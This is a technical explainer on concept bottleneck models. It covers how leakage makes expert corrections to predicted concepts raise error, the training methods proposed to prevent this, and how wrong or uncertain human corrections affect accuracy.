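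Both scores were close to zero for hard CBMs, as they should be. For models that do leak, Parisini and colleagues compared the two scores with their "intervention score". This is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concept values minus the model's own accuracy once every concept is set to its true value. Across eight test settings, the concepts-task score's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. The interconcept score's correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86, but in three of the eight settings it wasn't significant at the 5 per cent level.

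The intervention score differs from intervention harm. In the example with 0.9 and 0.6, corrections cut accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent, but the intervention score is zero because a label predictor trained on true values would also reach only 50 per cent. The correlations therefore show that leakier models tend to handle true values badly, but they don't measure how far accuracy falls when users correct the concepts.

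The scores also cover only single concepts and pairs, so they can miss information about the label that appears only when three or more concept values are combined.

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to look for the causes of leakage. Increasing λ reduced leakage, but never to zero, and values above about 10 often led to poorly trained label predictors. Logits leaked more than probabilities. Removing concepts from the training data increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear f for a nonlinear task increased leakage in 7 of 9, because the encoder learned to build the missing relationships into the concept values.

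Corrections can work poorly even without leakage, although they also claim that a poor response always means leakage has occurred. In the black tern example, false zeros can raise the error without any leakage. The timid encoder is another counterexample.

Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that concept embedding models with more leakage can respond better to corrections. In some of these models, the embedding that matches the true concept value carried more information about the label than the other embedding. A correction can then improve the answer by selecting the more informative embedding, even if f makes little use of the concept itself.

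### Can leakage be benign?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to remove all of it. When the concept set is incomplete, a model without leakage can't use information that the concepts leave out. On CUB with 22 concepts, an independently trained CBM was 47.6 per cent accurate, compared with 73.3 per cent for a hybrid model with 500 residual activations. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. The hybrid model's training included an extra loss on its fully corrected predictions.

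He also checked whether the hybrid model used the concepts in a similar way to the independent CBM. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models' label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.5, while a hybrid model trained without the extra loss shared 2.0 with the independent CBM.

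For leakage to be benign, each concept's representation must have a part that corrections overwrite, C̄ᵢ, and a residual part, Rᵢ, which they leave alone. Espinosa Zarlenga then sets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency**, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). For someone who already knows the true concepts, the residual parts reveal about as much about the label as the whole input does.
- **Localisation**, I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that a correction overwrites adds about as much information about the label, given the rest of the representation, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts.

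Sufficiency ensures that the model keeps the information that the concepts leave out. Localisation is meant to ensure that correcting the spur value affects the part of the model that stores information about spurs.

Both conditions describe what information the representation contains, but neither limits how f uses it. In the June paper, Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage necessary but not sufficient for a model to be both accurate and responsive to corrections, because its response to corrections also depends on the label predictor.

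### A proof that harm has no upper limit

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues proved that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. Their example has one known concept, c, and one missing concept, u. Each is present in half of all cases, independently of the other. With a spur as the known concept, it works as follows:

1. The label is y = c + b × u, where b is greater than 1, so the missing concept matters more than the spur.
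2. The encoder gets the spur wrong with probability p.
3. The residual activation r is 1 if the predicted spur value ĉ differs from u, and 0 if they are the same.
4. The label predictor compares ĉ with r. If they differ, it concludes that u is 1. Otherwise, it concludes that u is 0. It then outputs ĉ + b × u.

Before any correction, f always recovers u correctly because r was computed from the same ĉ that f receives, so the only error comes from the spur. If ĉ is then changed but r is not, f can recover the wrong u.

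Suppose b is 10 and a patient has both signs, so the true label is 11. The encoder misses the spur, giving ĉ = 0. This differs from u, which is 1, so r is 1. Because ĉ and r differ, the label predictor f computes u as 1 and outputs 10, which is off by 1. A radiologist then sets the spur value to 1. It now matches r, so f computes u as 0 and outputs 1, which is off by 10.

The squared error for this patient rises from 1 to 100. Across all patients, the average rises from p to b²p, so the harm is (b² − 1)p. If the encoder is wrong for 1 per cent of patients, the average rises from 0.01 to 1.

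Localisation holds exactly, because the true and predicted spur values each carry one bit of information about the label given r. Sufficiency does not quite hold, because someone who knows the true spur value can work out u from r only when the encoder has made no mistake. With p = 0.01, r provides about 0.92 of the 1 bit needed. Making p smaller brings this as close to 1 as desired, and b can then be made large enough for the harm to exceed any limit.

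The result doesn't depend on f being badly trained. The label predictor in the example outputs the possible label closest to the best prediction from ĉ and r. Using that best prediction directly makes the harm slightly larger.

However, the proof concerns squared error, not accuracy. The model gives the wrong label whenever the encoder misreads the spur, both before and after the correction. The correction makes the errors for those patients larger but doesn't change accuracy. The proof also doesn't cover exact sufficiency, which in this example would require an encoder that never makes mistakes.

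It is also unclear how often ordinary training would produce such a code. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks trained to do well after corrections will tend to find simpler solutions, in which each concept's information stays in its own place. The proof shows only that the two conditions can't guarantee this separation.

The two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Espinosa Zarlenga is also an author of the October paper, which makes precise a limitation he had already acknowledged. He disagrees more sharply with Parisini and colleagues, who advise against a concept-based approach when the concepts don't predict the label well enough and no more are available. He argues that this advice would rule out the approach for most realistic tasks. The proof doesn't settle that question, but it does mean that developers can't show a model is safe to correct by measuring its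 representations alone, and also have to test how f responds.

### How common harmful paths are

Verghese and colleagues ran such tests on synthetic data. Their models were linear, with five known concepts and five residual activations. The label also depended on 2, 5, 10 or 15 concepts that the models never received. They varied how much these missing concepts mattered and how the concepts were related, and trained 10,500 models in the main experiment.

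There were only five known concepts, so all 32 possible sets of corrections and all 120 orders could be tested. When training included no losses designed to prevent harm, 84 per cent of the paths were harmful.

This figure measures how often harm occurred, not how serious it was. In their related study of bird photographs, Verghese and colleagues counted a path as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate point was more than 0.00000001 above its starting value, so even a rise too small for a user to notice counted as harm.

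In the synthetic tests, missing information seems to have made harm more common without making the worst partial corrections worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in the importance of the missing concepts was associated with increases of 0.37 standard deviations in endpoint harm and 0.24 standard deviations in the share of harmful paths, but had no clear association with the maximum partial harm. On the bird photographs, however, less complete concept sets were also associated with a larger maximum partial harm.

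Verghese and colleagues point out that even with a complete concept set, correcting only one of several related concepts can lower accuracy, because it can create an unfamiliar combination, like the bird with two wing colours.

### Finding the cause when the error rises

Several of these causes can produce similar curves, so it helps to test them in order, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. **Check the values being written in.** Apply the usual corrections to cases where the encoder already had every concept right. If the error rises, look for hidden or unrecorded features stored as zeros. Leave those predictions unchanged and repeat the test.
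2. **Round the model's own predictions.** Replace each prediction with 0 or 1 without consulting the true values, as *Measuring What Matters* did. If f takes logits, use the values that the correction rule would write in. If the error still rises, f depends on the exact predicted values, because of either leakage or a lack of experience with extreme values.
3. **Follow the curve to the end.** Use several correction orders and plot the loss as well as accuracy. If the error rises and then recovers, suspect cancelling errors or unfamiliar mixtures of true and predicted values, and try correcting related concepts together.
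4. **Train new label predictors on the true concepts.** Parisini and colleagues recommend starting with a linear one and then trying more flexible ones. If a new predictor of the same kind does well where the original f does badly, the original hasn't learned to use true values. If only the flexible ones do well, the original f is probably too simple. If none of them matches the original model's accuracy before corrections, the concept set is probably incomplete, and the model is getting the missing information through leakage or a residual channel.
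5. **Measure leakage for each concept.** The scores can identify the concepts that are riskiest to correct. If λ is low, retrain with a higher value and check whether both the leakage and the rise in error shrink.
6. **Test the residual channel.** Train a probe to predict the encoder's errors, c − ĉ, from r. If it succeeds, the residual channel may be compensating for those errors, and corrections may count the same evidence twice. A failed probe doesn't clear the channel, because in the proof's example r alone reveals nothing about the encoder's mistakes.

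## Training models so that corrections help

Many of these faults arise in training, so developers who can retrain a model can prevent some of them. They can limit the information a concept value carries, or include corrections in training so that the label predictor f learns to handle them. Either approach may lower accuracy before correction, which matters because users correct so few concepts.

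### Hard concepts

The simplest limit is to pass f only 0 or 1 for each concept, so that small differences between values can't carry extra information.

Galliamov and colleagues measured how much accuracy jointly trained models lose by using hard concepts instead of soft ones. Before correction, accuracy on the CUB birds was 70.8 per cent with soft concepts and 65.0 per cent with hard ones. On the AwA2 animals, it was 87.6 and 85.3 per cent. With independent training, hard concepts did not reduce accuracy on CUB (64.4 per cent, against 63.9 for soft ones), presumably because f had learned from zeros and ones in both cases.

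The loss of accuracy is much larger when the concepts reveal little about the label. Almudévar and colleagues tested this on MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects, where the label was the object's shape and the concepts described other properties. An ordinary CBM was 99.9 per cent accurate, compared with 24.2 per cent for an autoregressive model with hard concepts. Most of the ordinary model's accuracy must have come from information that its concepts were not supposed to contain.

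### Penalising information about the input

Developers can also keep soft values and penalise the information they carry. In February 2026, Galliamov and colleagues proposed training a CBM to maximise

I(Z; Ĉ) + I(Ĉ; Y) − β · I(X; Ĉ)

where Z is a hidden layer before the concepts. The first two terms reward concept values that reflect the hidden layer and predict the label. The third penalises information about the input. This applies the information bottleneck principle, which favours the most compact representation that still predicts the label.

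These quantities are impractical to compute exactly, so Galliamov and colleagues use two approximations. One replaces the quantities with ordinary prediction losses and a term for the entropy of the concepts. The other estimates I(X; Ĉ) directly and adds β times the estimate to the usual losses. The two performed about equally well once the researchers stopped the entropy term from destabilising the encoder.

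The penalty usually raised accuracy before correction. On CUB, it added about 2 percentage points for the soft joint model and more than 4 for the independently trained hard model. On aPY, a more varied collection of objects and animals, the soft joint model improved from 79.7 to as much as 86.0 per cent. The changes on AwA2 were small and went in both directions. On CUB, the penalty also cut one leakage score for the soft joint model from 4.69 to 2.00.

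The penalty's accuracy gains are better established than the reason for them. I(X; Ĉ) includes information about the true concepts, so even a perfect spur detector incurs the penalty. The reward for I(Ĉ; Y) could also encourage leakage, because it favours any concept value that reveals the label. Galliamov and colleagues even found that the concept values of plain CBMs carried less information about the input than those of the penalised models. They suggest that plain CBMs discard useful information along with the noise. Experiments with six values of β were inconclusive.

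### Minimal CBMs

Almudévar and colleagues argue that CBMs never had a real bottleneck, because the concept loss doesn't limit what else a unit encodes. Suppose every X-ray with a spur gets a spur logit above 2 and every X-ray without one gets a logit below −2. The encoder can then use the difference between 2.1 and 2.2 to record the width of the joint or the brand of the X-ray machine without misclassifying any spurs. In the extreme case, one unit could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

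This can happen even when the extra information is useless for the task. In 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered objects, the concept layer of an ordinary CBM removed about 21 per cent of the uncertainty about an object's orientation, even though orientation had no bearing on the label.

Their minimal CBM penalises I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that unit j carries about the input beyond the true value of its concept. Unlike I(X; Ĉ), this is zero for a unit that records its concept and nothing else. In practice, the model has a target tⱼ for each unit, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Apart from constant factors, training minimises

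task loss + β · Σⱼ concept lossⱼ + γ · Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

The last term pulls the spur value towards 3 for every X-ray with a spur, so the value can carry less other information. Training also adds random noise to each value before passing it to f, so small differences become unreliable.

The added loss also provides a new rule for corrections. The radiologist writes in 3 to confirm a spur and −3 to reject one. Since f was trained on values scattered around these targets, she doesn't need to choose a percentile.

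Almudévar and colleagues also object that the usual rule derives the logit from the probability of the concept alone and ignores how common each logit is. By Bayes' rule, the likeliest logit for a confirmed concept depends on both. If the logits for knees with spurs cluster around 2, the likeliest logit for a confirmed spur is near 2, even though a logit of 6 would correspond to more certainty.

Minimal CBMs can also treat wing colour as one concept with several possible values. Correcting it to "red" sets the unit for red to 3 and the units for all other colours to 0, so the bird can't end up with two wing colours.

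The table shows accuracy (%) before correction for increasingly strong penalties. The models used 12 of 27 concept groups on CUB and 20 of 85 concepts on AwA2.

| Model | MPI3D | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 99.9 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 92.7 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| Minimal CBM, medium penalty | 46.0 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 24.9 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

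Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss of accuracy shows that the model relies less on information outside the concepts, so they don't consider it a fault. That is reasonable if the aim is a faithful explanation, but a radiologist who needs the right grade gets wrong answers more often.

A weak or medium penalty gave the best results after partial corrections on CUB and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The strong penalty helped more only when users corrected many concepts. Since people correct few, a weak penalty seems the better starting point. On AwA2, where none of the models leaked much, the penalty hardly changed how they responded to corrections.

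### Rehearsing corrections during training

Even if each concept value carries information only about its own concept, f may never have trained on a mixture of true and predicted values. Concept embedding models do train on such mixtures, because their training sets each concept to its true value with a probability of 0.25. *Learning to Receive Help* points out two weaknesses in this method. The training puts no extra penalty on errors made after many corrections, and it prepares the model for corrections made in random order.

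The intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead practises whole sequences of corrections. It does so together with the selection network that learns which concept to correct next. Each training step works as follows:

1. Set each group of concepts to its true values with a probability of 0.25.
2. Draw a number of further corrections, T, between 1 and a maximum that rises from 2 to 6 during training.
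3. Let the selection network choose T concepts one at a time, writing in each true value before the next choice.
4. Compute the task loss at the start and end of the sequence.

The prediction loss is then

(loss at start + 1.1ᵀ · loss at end) / (1 + 1.1ᵀ)

The end of the sequence gets 52 per cent of the weight after one correction and 64 per cent after six. The loss therefore penalizes a wrong answer more heavily when the model has received more corrections. The full training loss also includes the usual concept loss and a loss that trains the selection network to imitate the oracle.

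On CUB, IntCEM was 78.0 per cent accurate before correction, compared with 79.0 for an ordinary concept embedding model. On CelebA, where the concept set is incomplete, it was more accurate, at 38.1 per cent against 31.0. It predicted CUB's concepts slightly less accurately than the ordinary model, and the gap grew when training put more weight on imitating the oracle. Training took about four hours on average instead of two, because each pass through the data took about 60 per cent longer and IntCEM tended to need more passes, though the number varied widely between runs.

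In return, IntCEM improved more from corrections on all five tasks. On CUB and CelebA, correcting about a quarter of the concepts in random order raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points. After many corrections, IntCEM with random order was more accurate than the ordinary model with an oracle choosing each correction. Training IntCEM on random sequences of corrections instead of learned ones made the gains noticeably smaller.

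Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more leakage in IntCEM than in CBMs or ordinary concept embedding models, so IntCEM's gains from correction don't come from reduced leakage. Training can exploit the leakage by making the embedding that a correction selects more informative. Developers can also combine IntCEM with training that reduces leakage. When Galliamov and colleagues added their penalty to IntCEM on CUB, one leakage score fell from 8.74 to 6.15, and accuracy before correction rose from 75.9 to 77.8 per cent.

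### A loss on fully corrected inputs

Sampling sequences and training a selection network adds a lot of machinery. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes a simpler addition to training, the task loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = E[ L(y, f(c, r)) ]

This takes one more pass through f for each example. The ordinary task loss still trains f on predicted concepts, so f learns to use both kinds of input.

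The added loss also discourages the residual channel r from compensating for the encoder's mistakes, as happened in the earlier example where correcting the spur pushed the predicted grade too high. It instead favors using r for information that the true concepts lack.

But the loss applies only to the fully corrected input. A model with 50 concepts has about 10¹⁵ possible sets of partial corrections, and the loss does not directly constrain the model's predictions after any of them.

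### Penalising corrections that raise the loss

Verghese and colleagues add a second term, the monotonic loss, which compares the task loss just before and just after one more correction. Let S be the concepts already corrected, i the next one and ℓ_S the task loss for one training example at that point. The monotonic loss is

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S) ]

A correction that lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged costs nothing. One that raises it costs as much as the rise.

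The earlier example of two cancelling errors shows why this helps. The loss was the same before any correction and after both, so the full-correction loss gives no sign that anything goes wrong on the way. The monotonic loss looks at the individual corrections:

| Correction | Change in loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| a first | +1.23 | 1.23 |
| then b | −1.23 | 0 |
| b first | −0.40 | 0 |
| then a | +0.40 | 0.40 |

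If training samples all four equally often, the average penalty is 0.41.

With many concepts, training can't test every possible correction, so Verghese and colleagues draw five at random for each batch of examples. They first choose how many concepts are already correct, with every number equally likely, and then choose which ones. Drawing more than five added little benefit in their synthetic tests.

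The complete training loss is

L_task + λ_c · L_concept + λ_int · L_int + λ_mono · L_mono

Training treats the predicted concepts as fixed numbers when computing the monotonic loss, which is called stopping the gradient. Otherwise, the encoder could reduce the penalty by making its concept predictions worse. For example, if confirming a spur raises the loss from 0.4 to 0.6, the encoder could output a less accurate spur value that makes the loss 0.6 before the correction too, which would remove the penalty.

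When the gradient is stopped, the monotonic loss can change only f and the residual channel, while the ordinary concept and task losses still train the encoder. In the synthetic tests, concept error rose significantly when the gradient was not stopped, but the monotonic loss did not affect it when the gradient was stopped.

### The test on bird photographs

Verghese and colleagues then tested the losses on CUB, using the labels for individual photographs instead of the shared species descriptions. From the 312 available attributes, they built 80 sets of 50 concepts, chosen to range from less to more complete. For each set, they trained three hybrid CBMs with 32 residual activations: one without the added losses, one with the full-correction loss and one with both. All 240 models took their input from the same frozen CLIP image encoder. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders,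 using the same orders for all three models trained on a given set.

Without the added losses, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With the full-correction loss, the same corrections lowered the average task loss by 0.0019. However, in 91.2 per cent of the correction orders, the average task loss still rose above its uncorrected value at some point along the way.

Adding the monotonic loss cut that share to 51.4 per cent. The average maximum harm along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, a reduction of 92.6 per cent compared with the full-correction loss alone.

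The added losses barely changed accuracy before correction, which was 77.9 per cent without them, 78.2 with the full-correction loss and 78.1 with both. They made the concept predictions less accurate, raising the mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156 with the full-correction loss and to 0.146 with both.

The harm was small from the start. A rise of 0.0054 in average log loss is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right answer by about half a per cent of its value, for example from 0.600 to 0.597.

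Training with the full-correction loss made corrections safe but not very useful, since supplying all 50 true values lowered the average loss by only 0.0019. The monotonic loss can't fix this by itself, because it is zero for a model that predicts from r alone, without using its concepts. Developers should therefore check how much corrections improve the model, as well as how often they do harm.

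### Inputs unlike the training data

The methods so far assume that new images resemble the training images. A radiologist may be most useful when new images differ, for example when an X-ray is noisy but she can still see the spur. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) shows that corrections can be much less effective in these cases.

Researchers added noise to CUB photographs and corrected every concept. A plain CBM was as accurate on the noisy photographs as on the clean ones, but a concept embedding model was significantly less accurate on the noisy ones. The embedding model's vector for "present" still depends on the image after a correction, so noise distorts it even when the concept is right. The researchers call this leakage poisoning, because the extra image information in the vector improves accuracy on familiar images but lowers it on unfamiliar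 ones.

They also propose a minimum standard for corrections. Once a user has supplied some true concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that uses only those values. If confirming two signs is enough to identify severe arthritis 80 per cent of the time, the model should be at least 80 per cent accurate after those two corrections, however noisy the image.

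Their remedy, the mixture of concept embeddings model (MixCEM), splits each concept's representation into two parts. One is a global embedding, which is the same for every image. The other is a residual embedding computed from the image. For a concept that is present, the model combines them as

global embedding + (1 − H(p)) × residual embedding

where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1. It does the same for the "absent" embedding and then mixes the two as an ordinary concept embedding model does.

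At p = 0.99, the model keeps about 92 per cent of the residual. At 0.9, it keeps 53 per cent, and at 0.5, where the prediction is most uncertain, it keeps none. If the model predicts a spur at 0.5 and the radiologist confirms it, f receives only the global embedding for "present", which the noise can't affect.

Three features of training support this design:

- An extra loss measures the task error when f receives only the global embeddings that match the true concepts. It is similar to the full-correction loss, but leaves out everything that depends on the image.
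- Training randomly drops some of the residual embeddings, so f learns to work without them. At test time, the model averages its predictions over 50 such random samples.
- Training sets each concept to its true value with a probability of 0.25, as in ordinary concept embedding models.

Before correction, MixCEM was about as accurate on clean images as the best alternatives. On CUB, it scored 76.5 per cent, against 76.7 for an ordinary concept embedding model. On AwA2 with a tenth of the concepts, it scored 88.7 against 90.1. It also responded to corrections on clean images at least as well as IntCEM, without sampling sequences of corrections during training.

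The advantage was larger on noisy images. On the reduced AwA2, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48 per cent higher than the ordinary embedding model's and 41 per cent higher than IntCEM's. Among models with a path for extra information, only MixCEM usually met the minimum standard. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, where the concept labels are unreliable.

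MixCEM also did better on TravelingBirds, where the usual backgrounds change at test time. It beat IntCEM by more than 10 percentage points when the concept set was incomplete and every available concept was corrected.

With a quarter of CUB's concepts and no corrections, corrupting 5 per cent of the pixels still cut MixCEM's accuracy from 74.5 per cent to 29.7 per cent. The ordinary embedding model did worse, at 24.1 per cent. Corrections did not always bring MixCEM back to its accuracy on clean images, because they can't replace information about concepts that the model doesn't have.

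The remedy also depends on the model becoming less certain when an image is unfamiliar. Concept predictions did become less certain on the noisy birds, but another kind of shift might make the encoder confidently wrong. If it gives a spur a probability of 0.01 and the radiologist changes this to 1, the correction selects the "present" embedding, but the model still adds 92 per cent of the residual, which may be misleading. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also point out that if the image is so poor that the expert can't judge a concept either, nobody can correct it, and its residual may continue to mislead f.

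### What remains unsolved

Even with both of Verghese and colleagues' losses, about half of the correction orders on CUB still passed through a harmful point. They sample corrections at random during training, while a user might follow a checklist or start with the most uncertain concepts. Some of the random combinations may also be implausible, such as a bird with two wing colours, so the model may get too little training on realistic ones.

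The monotonic loss can use a chosen order of corrections instead of random orders. With ten concepts, there are 5,120 ways to add one correction to a set of earlier ones, but a radiologist who always follows the same checklist uses only ten of them. A hospital could train on those ten and test every one before using the model. Verghese and colleagues leave training for particular selection rules to future work, so it isn't known how much harm this would prevent. A model trained for one checklist might respond badly when a radiologist skips a sign or checks the signs in a different order.

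## Corrections that are wrong or uncertain

The training methods above use only correct corrections, and most intervention curves are measured by replacing predicted concepts with their ground-truth labels. But a radiologist can misread an X-ray, and so can a language model that answers in her place. Whether their corrections help depends first on how accurate the encoder's predictions already were.

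### The break-even point

Suppose the encoder is right about a concept with probability p and the corrector with probability q. If the corrector overwrites every value, concept accuracy changes from p to q, so it rises only when q is greater than p. For example, if the encoder is right about bone spurs 90 per cent of the time, a radiologist who overwrites every value must be right more than 90 per cent of the time to improve accuracy.

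For yes-or-no values, a person who overwrites every prediction gets the same result as if she changed only the ones she disagrees with, because overwriting a value with the same answer has no effect. Suppose the encoder is right 90 per cent of the time, she is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the encoder is right in 18 per cent of cases, and only she is right in 8 per cent. If her answer always replaces the encoder's, accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent.

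She can still help by overwriting only the values that the encoder predicts with low confidence. The table compares two radiologists who are each right 80 per cent of the time overall.

| Encoder's prediction | Share of values (%) | Encoder right (%) | First radiologist right (%) | Second radiologist right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 80 | 97.5 | 80 | 86.25 |
| Doubtful | 20 | 60 | 80 | 55 |
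| All | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

If the first radiologist overwrites only the doubtful values, concept accuracy rises from 90 to 94 per cent. The break-even point drops from 90 to 60 per cent because the encoder is only 60 per cent accurate on those values. The second radiologist struggles with the same X-rays as the encoder, so her corrections lower accuracy to 89 per cent. Whether corrections help therefore depends on how accurate the corrector is on the values she is asked about.

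### Three correctors for the same robots

*Measuring What Matters* compares three correctors on cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. A program draws each robot from a list of body parts, so the researchers know every true concept value and the rule that sets the label. In one version, a robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees. Only one robot in eight is a Drent, so a model that always predicts "Glorp" is 87.5 per cent accurate. The images are just 32 pixels wide, and the encoder does no better than chance on two of the three concepts that determine the label.

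The table gives the accuracy (%) of a plain CBM whose concepts match the labelling rule, after corrections from three sources. Its accuracy before any corrections was 83.9%. The perfect corrector supplies true values. The expert is simulated and makes mistakes. The third corrector is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answers questions about a sharper image, 224 pixels wide.

| Corrector | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
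|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| Expert | 89.8 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Language model | 84.7 | 85.1 | 87.5 |

With at most one correction per robot, the expert achieved about half the gain of the perfect corrector. The language model raised accuracy by 0.8 points, less than the standard error of the starting accuracy. Even when the language model answered every question, the CBM only matched the accuracy of always answering "Glorp". These are averages over four training runs.

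The benchmark's main version uses a different rule that makes the two types equally common, and averages ten runs. The pattern was similar. With at most one correction allowed, accuracy rose from 84.5 per cent to 88.6 per cent when the expert made the corrections, and fell to 83.9 per cent when the language model did.

Nearly all of that difference came from one concept, knees. The expert was right about knees for 80 per cent of the robots, and the language model for 50 per cent, which is chance level. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, their results swapped too, with the language model's rising to 88.5 per cent and the expert's falling to 84.0. Swapping the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Knees probably matter so much because the selection rule favours concepts that the encoder is uncertain about. A corrector's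 average accuracy over all seven concepts would not reveal this weakness.

In the main version, the CBM's accuracy also fell as the expert made more corrections, from 88.6 per cent with at most one correction to 86.6 with up to three and 86.0 with all of them. The break-even rule suggests that this happened because the later corrections reach concepts that the encoder already predicts well, where an expert who makes mistakes would introduce more errors than they fix.

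### A model that corrections hardly move

Even a good corrector can't help if corrections don't affect the model's output. The benchmark also includes a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a distribution over vectors, so a wide distribution can indicate uncertainty. A correction replaces the concept's vector with a learned vector for "present" or "absent".

In the version where Drents are rare, this model answered "Glorp" for every robot. Perfect corrections to up to one concept left its accuracy at 87.5 per cent, and perfect corrections to up to three left it at 87.2 per cent. Accuracy reached 91.6 per cent only when the corrector supplied every value.

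The researchers trace this to how the two vectors are trained. Training fits them only to match the concept detector, and a detector at chance gives nearly the same output whether or not a robot has knees. The vectors for "present" and "absent" therefore end up almost identical. If they were (0.50, 0.20) and (0.49, 0.21), switching from one to the other would change each of the label predictor's inputs by only 0.01.

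In a concept embedding model, random corrections during training let the task loss push each concept's two embeddings apart wherever the difference helps to predict the label. The model's accuracy rose from 86.4 to 93.2 per cent with up to one perfect correction, even though its detector worked from the same poor images.

The probabilistic model failed differently under the balanced rule. Its vectors did move the prediction, but not reliably towards the right answer. Setting its concepts to its own rounded predictions lowered accuracy on the selected robots by 15.3 points. Setting them to the true values raised accuracy by only 3.2 points, compared with 25.4 for the plain CBM.

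### What people changed in two experiments

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reports two experiments with 705 people. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the CBM classified correctly. The CBM used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds.

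The researchers assigned participants at random to four levels of support. The table shows how often the participants' own final answers were right (%).

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts that the user could change | 83 | 83 |

In the email task, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none. In the bird task, only the two kinds that showed concepts led to a statistically significant improvement. The three supported groups did not differ significantly from one another in either task, and people who could change the concepts did at most a point better than people who could only read them.

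In the email task, participants changed 22 per cent of the concepts the model had predicted incorrectly and 9 per cent of those it had predicted correctly. In the bird task, the figures were 33 and 5 per cent.

These rates give another break-even point. With yes-or-no concepts, changing a wrong value makes it right, and changing a right value makes it wrong. If the model gets a share e of the concepts wrong, the email participants' changes improve concept accuracy only when

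0.22 × e > 0.09 × (1 − e)

which means that e must be above 29 per cent. For the birds, the threshold is about 13 per cent. The calculation treats every change as a sincere correction, although some participants may have switched a concept just to see what would happen.

The participants' decisions are consistent with this. In the email task, participants were right 82 per cent of the time when they had changed a concept and 83 per cent when they hadn't. In the bird task, they were right 88 per cent of the time after a change and 79 per cent without one. However, participants chose when to make changes, so the 9-point gap may partly reflect which participants made changes, and on which birds.

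About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy on the birds to 86 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for participants who saw only the label, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.049). But the people who remained may have been more motivated. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference for the emails, which suggests that motivation alone doesn't explain the gain. However, motivated people might also need clear concepts before their effort improves their accuracy.

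Correct answers were easier to establish in the bird task, because the researchers picked photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the annotations by hand. Whether an email conveys "time pressure" is more a matter of opinion, so some of the changes counted as wrong in the email task may have been reasonable disagreements.

### Entering doubt instead of a yes or no

Someone who can't tell whether a spur is there can enter a probability. In the first worked example, the probability of severe arthritis was 0.77 with the spur set to 1, and it falls to 0.68 with the spur set to 0.7.

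In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) found that models often handle uncertain corrections badly. They simulated doubt about chest X-ray findings and about handwritten digits that a model had to add. In models trained only on definite concept labels, even a little doubt made corrections much less effective. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in those labels did harm.

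People also tend to express doubt in words, which someone has to convert into numbers. CUB's annotators marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". When Collins and colleagues tried different probabilities for "probably", the choice sometimes greatly changed the benefit of corrections.

A word like "probably" also doesn't show which values the doubt applies to. Suppose someone says that a wing is "probably" red, and there are ten possible colours. If "probably" means 0.7 and the doubt covers every colour, the model receives 0.7 for red and 0.3 for each of the other nine, a total of 3.4 for a wing that has only one colour. If the person was only hesitating between red and orange, 0.7 for red, 0.3 for orange and 0 for the rest would be much closer to what they meant. In the tests on CUB, assuming that the doubt covers every value could make corrections much less useful.

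To avoid guessing, Collins and colleagues built an interface in which people select the plausible values and drag a bar to set the probability of each. They asked 89 people to each annotate all 28 concept groups for two bird photographs, which gave 4,984 answers. About half of the photographs were ones the models had misclassified.

Most people gave reasonable probabilities, but they tended to go too low for unlikely values and too high for likely ones. The most common entries were 0 and 100 per cent. Used as corrections, the answers fixed some wrong predictions but also made some right ones wrong, even when a near-ideal rule, which needs the true label, chose the concepts to correct. Models trained on CUB's coarser uncertainty labels handled these corrections better, but not perfectly.

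A hospital could use a radiologist's past answers to rescale the probabilities she enters. If the bone spurs she marks as 90 per cent likely are present 75 per cent of the time, the model should receive 0.75. If she answers "I don't know", the model should keep the encoder's estimate. Entering 0.5 would overwrite an estimate of, say, 0.95 even though she has added no information.

### Learning when to ask an expert

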